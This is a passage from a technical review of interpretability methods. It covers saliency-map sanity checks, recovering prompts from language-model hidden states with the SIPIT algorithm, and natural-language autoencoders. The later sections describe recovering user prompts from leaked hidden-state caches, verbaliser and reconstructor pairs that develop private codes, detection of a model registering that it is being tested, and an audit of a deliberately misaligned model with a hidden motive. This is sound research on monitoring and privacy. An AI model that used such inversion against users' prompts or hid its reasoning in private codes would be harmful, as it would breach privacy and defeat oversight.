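If a picture shows what a network has learned, it should change when a researcher destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods for making saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter for a prediction. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks. After each block, they compared the new map with the original. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

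When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, the ordinary gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map did not, however many layers they randomised. When they multiplied the input by the gradient, the ranking of positive and negative values lost its agreement with the original almost as soon as the top layers became random, but people could still make out the bird in the photograph. The input's structure still dominated when they multiplied it by random numbers instead of a gradient. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

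In another test, small networks were trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing with shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although there was no real connection between digits and labels to explain.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found, in *When Explanations Lie*, that the fault was common. All but one of the methods they tested that alter the rules of back-propagation ignored the later layers. Several did so because their backward pass multiplies many matrices without negative entries. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the perpendicular signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying again gives (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.98. After enough layers, every signal points in nearly the same direction,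 so the selected feature can change only the size of the result. Sixt and colleagues detect this by starting the backward pass from random numbers and measuring how much the results converge.

Visual inspection is unlikely to catch such failures. In a user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants rejected a network with a randomised top layer because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its explanations.

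However, the randomisation test also has problems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that its results depend on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation passed on specially built images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise gets an excellent score, because the test rewards dissimilar maps and two noisy maps have nothing in common. Even an accurate method should produce somewhat similar maps before and after the upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can respond to it, so the lake should stay unmarked after randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

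More recent work adds comparisons with randomised networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating a randomised network as the null hypothesis, so a finding counts only if the same analysis of random weights does not also produce it. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather and climate networks, compares the trained network's explanations with those of five randomised copies. It also compares both sets of explanations with the input, which would reveal copying.

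For a method like Shu's, a researcher would have to refit the maps after randomising the weights, because the old maps fail on any new network. If the refitted maps gave equally good pictures, the resemblance to the source would come from the network's structure and the photograph, not from anything the network had learned.

### Changing the feature inside the network

In an intervention, a researcher changes a feature inside the network and measures the effect on the output. Shu did this with ResNet18, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32, using 16 correctly classified bird photographs for each, and measured the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. At each of four depths, Shu ranked the channels by their activation times the gradient of the margin and selected the top 1, 4, 8 or 16, giving 48 settings across the three networks.

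In all 48 settings, replacing the selected channels with their average values over other photographs lowered the margin more than replacing random channels did. Setting them to zero gave the same result. At the last depth, replacing the channels with the most negative scores had the opposite effect in all 12 cases. These results are good evidence that the selected channels affect the prediction, though they were likely given how the channels were ranked. The ranking score, activation times gradient, is a first-order estimate of how much the margin falls when a channel is set to zero.

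Shu never fed a picture back into the network, so the 48 results don't show whether the pictures are right. The margins would have changed by the same amounts if every picture had been a grey square or a copy of the photograph. For example, setting any one of ViT-B/32's 49 patch positions to zero at layer 14 left the margin unchanged, because the classifier uses only a separate, fiftieth position. The inversion method still returned a picture for each patch.

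A researcher can test the picture itself by changing the parts of the input that the picture marks as important and checking whether the feature changes. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test for predictions, replacing parts of photographs with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation did better than the ordinary gradient on their test, although it fails the randomisation test.

In the two-unit network, all three inputs affect the feature (3, 0). Lowering either the first or the second input by 1 changes the feature to (2, 0), so those two matter equally. Lowering the third input from 3 to 0 changes it to (3, 1). The Wiener estimate (2.4, 0.6, 0) misleadingly suggests that the first input matters most and the third not at all, even though the method used the correct Jacobian.

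### The tests in order

A researcher can run the tests in roughly this order, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Invert a feature of zeros.** A blank result rules out a fixed picture that the method adds to every output. It does not rule out copying.
2. **Invert another input's feature through the source's Jacobians.** If the picture changes, the feature contributes to it. If the picture stays the same, its resemblance to the source is not evidence about the feature.
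3. **Invert random numbers through the source's Jacobians.** If different random features give different pictures, the backward pass has not collapsed into a single direction.
4. **Invert several parts of the same feature.** Different pictures rule out a method that always returns the whole source. Repeating the test with values from another input shows whether the values matter or only the selection.
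5. **Compare the picture with the source and its edges.** A clear difference from both rules out a plain copy and a simple outline. A close match does not prove copying, because some features do preserve the whole input.
6. **Change the input where the picture marks it as important, and where it does not.** If only the marked changes affect the feature, the picture is unlikely to be pointing to the wrong places. This test can also expose a copy, which marks everything.
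7. **Intervene on the feature.** A change in the output rules out a feature that the network does not use for that prediction. It cannot support the picture.
8. **Randomise the weights, refit any maps and invert again.** A much worse or very different picture rules out an explanation based only on the network's structure and the input. Noisy pictures pass this test too easily, so a pass counts only if the original picture also passes the swap test.

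## Inverting the hidden states of language models

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length, whereas an image can change by any small amount. A language model can therefore compress a long prompt into a few thousand numbers that no other prompt produces, even though counting dimensions would suggest that this is impossible.

### Why different prompts almost always get different states

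A transformer language model starts by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each layer then updates the list at every position, using only the lists at that position and earlier ones. The list at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. The last position's state can depend on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. In the terms of the earlier sections, this state is the feature and the prompt is the source input.

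The two-unit network shows why an input is easier to identify when it comes from a finite set. The inputs (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 4) both have the feature (3, 0), because both give the totals 3 and −2. For a unit with weights a, b and c, the two inputs give the totals 2a + b + 3c and a + 2b + 4c, which are equal only if a = b + c. Both units in the network, with weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), satisfy this equation. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability zero, and changing the first unit's second weight from 1 to 1.01 makes its totals 3.01 and 3.02. If the network only receives inputs from a finite list, there are finitely many pairs to distinguish, and random weights satisfy none of the corresponding equations, with probability one. If the inputs can take any value, there are infinitely many pairs, and no choice of weights distinguishes them all.

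This argument can fail with ReLU. The inputs (−2, 1, 3) and (−3, 1, 3) both switch off both units, so both inputs have the feature (0, 0). Slightly different weights would still leave the units off. A smooth function such as log(1 + eᵗ), which is never flat, turns the first unit's totals of −1 and −2 into 0.31 and 0.13, so the two features differ.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any two different prompts have different hidden states at the last position with probability one. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most text generators. Every operation must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives its exact value near any point. Attention, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU does not. The vocabulary and the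 maximum prompt length must be finite. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform one, and training must take a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Take two different prompts, and let g(θ) be the squared distance between their last states when the model has weights θ. Because g is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area.
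2. Rule out the first possibility by finding one set of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in the last token, weights that pass the last embedding and its position straight through will do. If they first differ earlier, an attention head that looks almost only at that position will do.
3. Repeat this for every pair of prompts. There are finitely many pairs, so all the bad weights together still have no volume, and a random initialisation avoids them.
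4. Show that training does not lead to the bad weights. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weight space. But it is locally reversible, except on a set with no volume, so it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

Someone can still construct a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping them changes nothing in any layer. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between states, and it treats the weights as exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to each layer separately and points out that real training rounds every update. The proof also doesn't cover common practices such as clipping the weights or gradients.

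Since the theorem does not cover real training exactly, Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code through each model and compared the last states of all pairs, about 5 billion. No pair was closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

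A sample of 100,000 prompts is tiny, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The researchers also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. For Google's small Gemma 3 model, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. This test is tougher because it focuses on prompts that are more likely to collide, but the case for injectivity over all prompts still rests on the theorem.

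### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

If only one prompt produces a state, a search still has to find it. Trying all 10⁹⁴ prompts is impossible. SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this by using the hidden states at every position of the prompt, all from the same layer. The state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, so the algorithm can recover them in order:

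1. Run each candidate for the first token through the model and compare its state with the recorded state at position 1.
2. Keep the token that matches.
3. Add each candidate for the second token to the recovered first one, and compare with the recorded state at position 2.
4. Continue until the last position.

Recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 of them random tokens.

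| Method | Mean time per prompt | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 28 seconds | 100% |
| The same search in random order | 3,890 seconds | 100% |
| HardPrompts | 6,133 seconds | 0% |

HardPrompts, a general method that uses gradients to search for a whole prompt at once, recovered nothing, although the theorem implies that there is only one prompt to find. Its search could not reach that prompt, whereas Shu's preimage searches on images found good matches that looked nothing like the source.

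SIPIT tolerates some error in the recorded states. If the smallest distance between two candidates' states at a position is Δ, the right token's state remains the closest to the recorded one as long as the error is below Δ/2. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested SIPIT on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each model, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token on average.

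The method needs the hidden state at every position, which limits where it applies. An attacker might get all of these states from a leaked cache, because systems that serve language models often store intermediate results for every token. An attacker with only the final state would have to recover the whole prompt from one list of numbers. The theorem implies that this list identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

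### Where exact recovery stops

The guarantee covers sequences of real tokens, not arbitrary embeddings. In GPT-2 small, each embedding has 768 numbers, so 16 tokens enter the first layer as 12,288 numbers, while the last state has only 768. If a search can change the embeddings freely, at least 11,520 independent directions leave the last state unchanged to first order. This is the same problem as with images, and a search over embeddings may return a list of numbers that corresponds to no text. (Shu's GPT-2 inverses are lists of numbers of this kind.)

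Limited precision also forces some prompts to collide. A state of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, has 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state whatever the weights are. As in the same count for images, almost all of these prompts are random sequences, so real documents need not collide. The limit does not apply to SIPIT, which has another 65,536 bits for each additional token.

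Von Strauss studied how close real models come to collisions, using 100,000 texts and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. The margin m is the smallest distance between the states of any two texts in the set. If rounding moves every state by less than m/2, no two states can become equal. Rounding each of d numbers to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves a state by at most √d × δ/2, so any step smaller than m/√d keeps the states distinct. For a width of 4,096, this bound is m/64.

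Rounding the stored states to 8 bits per number caused no collisions in the sample. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding method partly explains this. Von Strauss set the range for each layer by its largest value, R, and divided it into 15 steps, so any number smaller than R/15 in size became zero. A single very large value can therefore erase most of the detail in a layer, and a finer rounding method would probably cause fewer collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, where the model still computes its states at higher precision.

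Von Strauss's results are only weak evidence that longer prompts are harder to tell apart by their hidden states. Von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. The lowest 1 per cent of these ratios fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in larger models. But unrelated prompts differ at almost every position, so the divisor grows with length, and the ratio would fall even if the states stayed equally far apart. The margin between states, measured relative to their size, was fairly stable.

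### Reading a state from inputs that nearly share it

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a researcher fails to find some information in a hidden state, the information is still there. This is right in the exact sense of their theorem, but two states may differ so little that the difference affects nothing later in the model. Even if a state identifies the whole prompt, down to a misplaced comma, it does not show which parts affect the model's next word.

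Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, compared the directions in which the hidden states of different prompts differ with the directions in which a small change most affects the next-token probabilities. On a scale where 1 means that the two match exactly, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Much of the difference between prompts therefore lies in directions to which the predictions are less sensitive. However, sensitivity to small changes is only a rough guide to which directions the model uses. When Bell removed the 128 most sensitive directions from a middle-layer state in Mistral-7B, the predictions hardly changed.

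*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), an older method, does not require an exact match. It defines the information in an activation by the set of inputs that produce that activation to within a tolerance. If all the sentences in that set have John as their subject and nothing else in common, the activation encodes that the subject is John.

Listing every input is impractical, so one method trains a small decoder to generate inputs from an activation. Adding noise to the activation and making the decoder's choices more random produces more varied inputs. The method runs each one through the original model and keeps it only if the resulting activation is within a set tolerance of the original. A poor decoder can therefore miss matching inputs, but it cannot add false ones.

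Huang and colleagues tested a small transformer that counted letters. Given "vzzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it had to output the number of times v appears before the bar. They examined its activations for an input with three g's. After the first attention step, all the generated inputs within the tolerance had g as the letter to count, but some contained four g's instead of three. After the next processing step, only inputs with a count of three remained. In the second layer, at the colon, the count was still three but the letter could be c or m. The model had kept the count, which it needed for the answer, and largely dropped the letter. To confirm this, they replaced activations with those from an input that differed in one letter, and the effect on the answer followed the path they had predicted.

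They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences that introduce two people and stop as one hands something to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. The sentences generated for one attention head varied, but the recipient's name stayed the same. This agreed with earlier work that had identified the head's role with other methods.

The result depends largely on the tolerance. For the full last state, a tolerance of zero would admit only the source prompt, and a very large one would admit every prompt. Huang and colleagues tried several values and chose ones that gave coherent concepts. This is reasonable for generating hypotheses, but because they chose the tolerance for coherence, a concept's coherence is not independent evidence that the model uses it. The causal tests therefore matter more.

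### Describing a state in words

A researcher may prefer a direct description to a set of similar inputs. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for producing one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. It uses two further copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes a hidden state h and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to produce h again. Training adjusts both to minimise

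‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average state, and 1 if it returns h exactly.

This resembles the re-encoding match of the earlier sections, but a re-encoded image is run through the network under study, so the result is a fact about that network. Here the text is a description instead of an input, and its fit is measured with a second trained model, the reconstructor. A verbaliser that always wrote "cat" for states about dogs and "dog" for states about cats would get a perfect score if the reconstructor had learned the same swap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related to the content of h.

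Two additions to the training kept the text readable. The researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source text, which alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the pair on the reconstruction objective, with a penalty to discourage the verbaliser from drifting from its initial style. Without the first stage, some runs ended in garbled text even as the score rose. With both additions, the score reached 0.6 to 0.8. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and reordered the points, and the score fell only slightly.

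The descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, the model was completing a rhyme and was likely to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced words about rabbits in the description with words about mice, used the reconstructor to convert this edit into a change to the hidden state, and applied that change. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which would be unlikely if the description had no connection to the state.

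The same descriptions often contained false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. General themes were more often right than specific claims. On average, deleting a true claim reduced reconstruction quality more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

### Testing the score claim by claim

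*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a published verbaliser for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, by replacing individual claims in its descriptions with false ones and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the score for an unrelated state and 1 is perfect. But only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims changed the score by more than 0.05 when made false, and 4.2 per cent changed it by more than 0.02.

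The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that do matter. In a control, the same kind of measurement detected a topic known to be in the state only 28 per cent of the time. Even so, the gap between the score and the individual claims is large. Paraphrasing a description left the score high, but masking its content words made it drop sharply, so the score seems to depend on the general subject. Separate linear classifiers also recovered specific facts from the states about a third as accurately as the subject. These results are consistent with the injectivity theorem, because every prompt can produce a different state without every fact being easy to read from it.

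Dingeto also trained verbalisers on invented stories, where the true content of each state was known. In all five ordinary runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser could hardly use the false wording, but it could still use the true claims. This is an example of the cat-and-dog swap, although in small artificial models.

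Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor could be used to separate true descriptions from false ones, by selecting the description whose reconstruction was closest to the hidden state. When the alternatives described other states, this method selected the verbaliser's own description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives differed from it in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the method selected it only 60.2 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval, 47 to 73 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

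One claim has so little effect because changing one token moves the reconstructor's output by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to its existing error of about 22 degrees from the true state. The angle to the true state therefore grows from 22 to about 22.06 degrees. Replacing the whole description with one for another state adds about 24 degrees.

Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's description is true before the edit, which is doubtful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to check the claims in such descriptions against the source text. For the published Qwen-2.5-7B verbaliser, it judged 92.6 per cent of claims to be unsupported or contradicted. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50 per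 cent. The single-claim test also covered only 35 conversations, and the experiment included only claims that the conversation itself could settle.

Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and poor writing became more common as the reconstruction improved. The Anthropic researchers had found that the rate of false claims in their own models stayed roughly constant during training, so the increase may depend on the model or on how claims are counted.

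Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction criterion itself is flawed, because a text can contain enough information to pick out a state without describing it, as a catalogue number does for a book. They raise the same objection to one of the method's main uses, detecting that a model represents a situation as a test when its answers do not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing less often when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that recorded only how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. The experiment shows that the descriptions track something relevant, but not that "the model believes it is being tested" is the right description.

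### Attempts to repair the method

One repair changes what the score rewards. Under the original score, the reconstructor does best by returning the average of all the states that fit the text, scaled to the standard length, much as an image decoder trained on squared error returns an average image. A text that narrows the possibilities without moving the average therefore does not improve the score. For example, suppose the state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions did. Lek and colleagues instead train the reconstructor to recover the state from a noisy copy and the text. Knowing that the direction is horizontal then helps, because the noisy copy shows roughly which way the state points. Across three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the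 growth of unsupported claims. But the new score still rewards any wording that helps the reconstruction, including false wording.

Denamganaï suggests adding a training term that rewards descriptions that distinguish true accounts from closely matched false ones. This addresses the weakness directly, but it requires accounts that someone can reliably label as true or false.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another language model during a short final stage of training to check claims against the source text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false. They also gave the verbaliser states from many layers and earlier positions, which improved results on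 most of their tests. As with the image methods that match several layers, however, the extra information makes it harder to tell which state a description reflects.

Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer. They suggest that the verbaliser drops information that helps the reconstruction little in favour of information that helps it more.

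Dingeto's repair, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of its reader. It adds small linear predictors during the model's training so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its states. In the invented stories, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly and the private codes disappeared. On a small pretrained model, Pythia-160M, about 45 per cent of the verbaliser's stated words were true, compared with 6 per cent without the repair. Independent linear classifiers read the facts more reliably than the verbaliser expressed them. RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and it has to be trained into the model.

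Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, warns that the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers read them for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other methods before relying on a finding. False statements about the text are easy to catch by reading it, but errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch, and the factual checks of Bazzani and Mossing do not cover them, because there is no source text to compare them with. The method also requires a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every state. In a test where an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data, the descriptions raised the success rate from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent. Anthropic presents this cautiously, as a result from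 an artificial setting.
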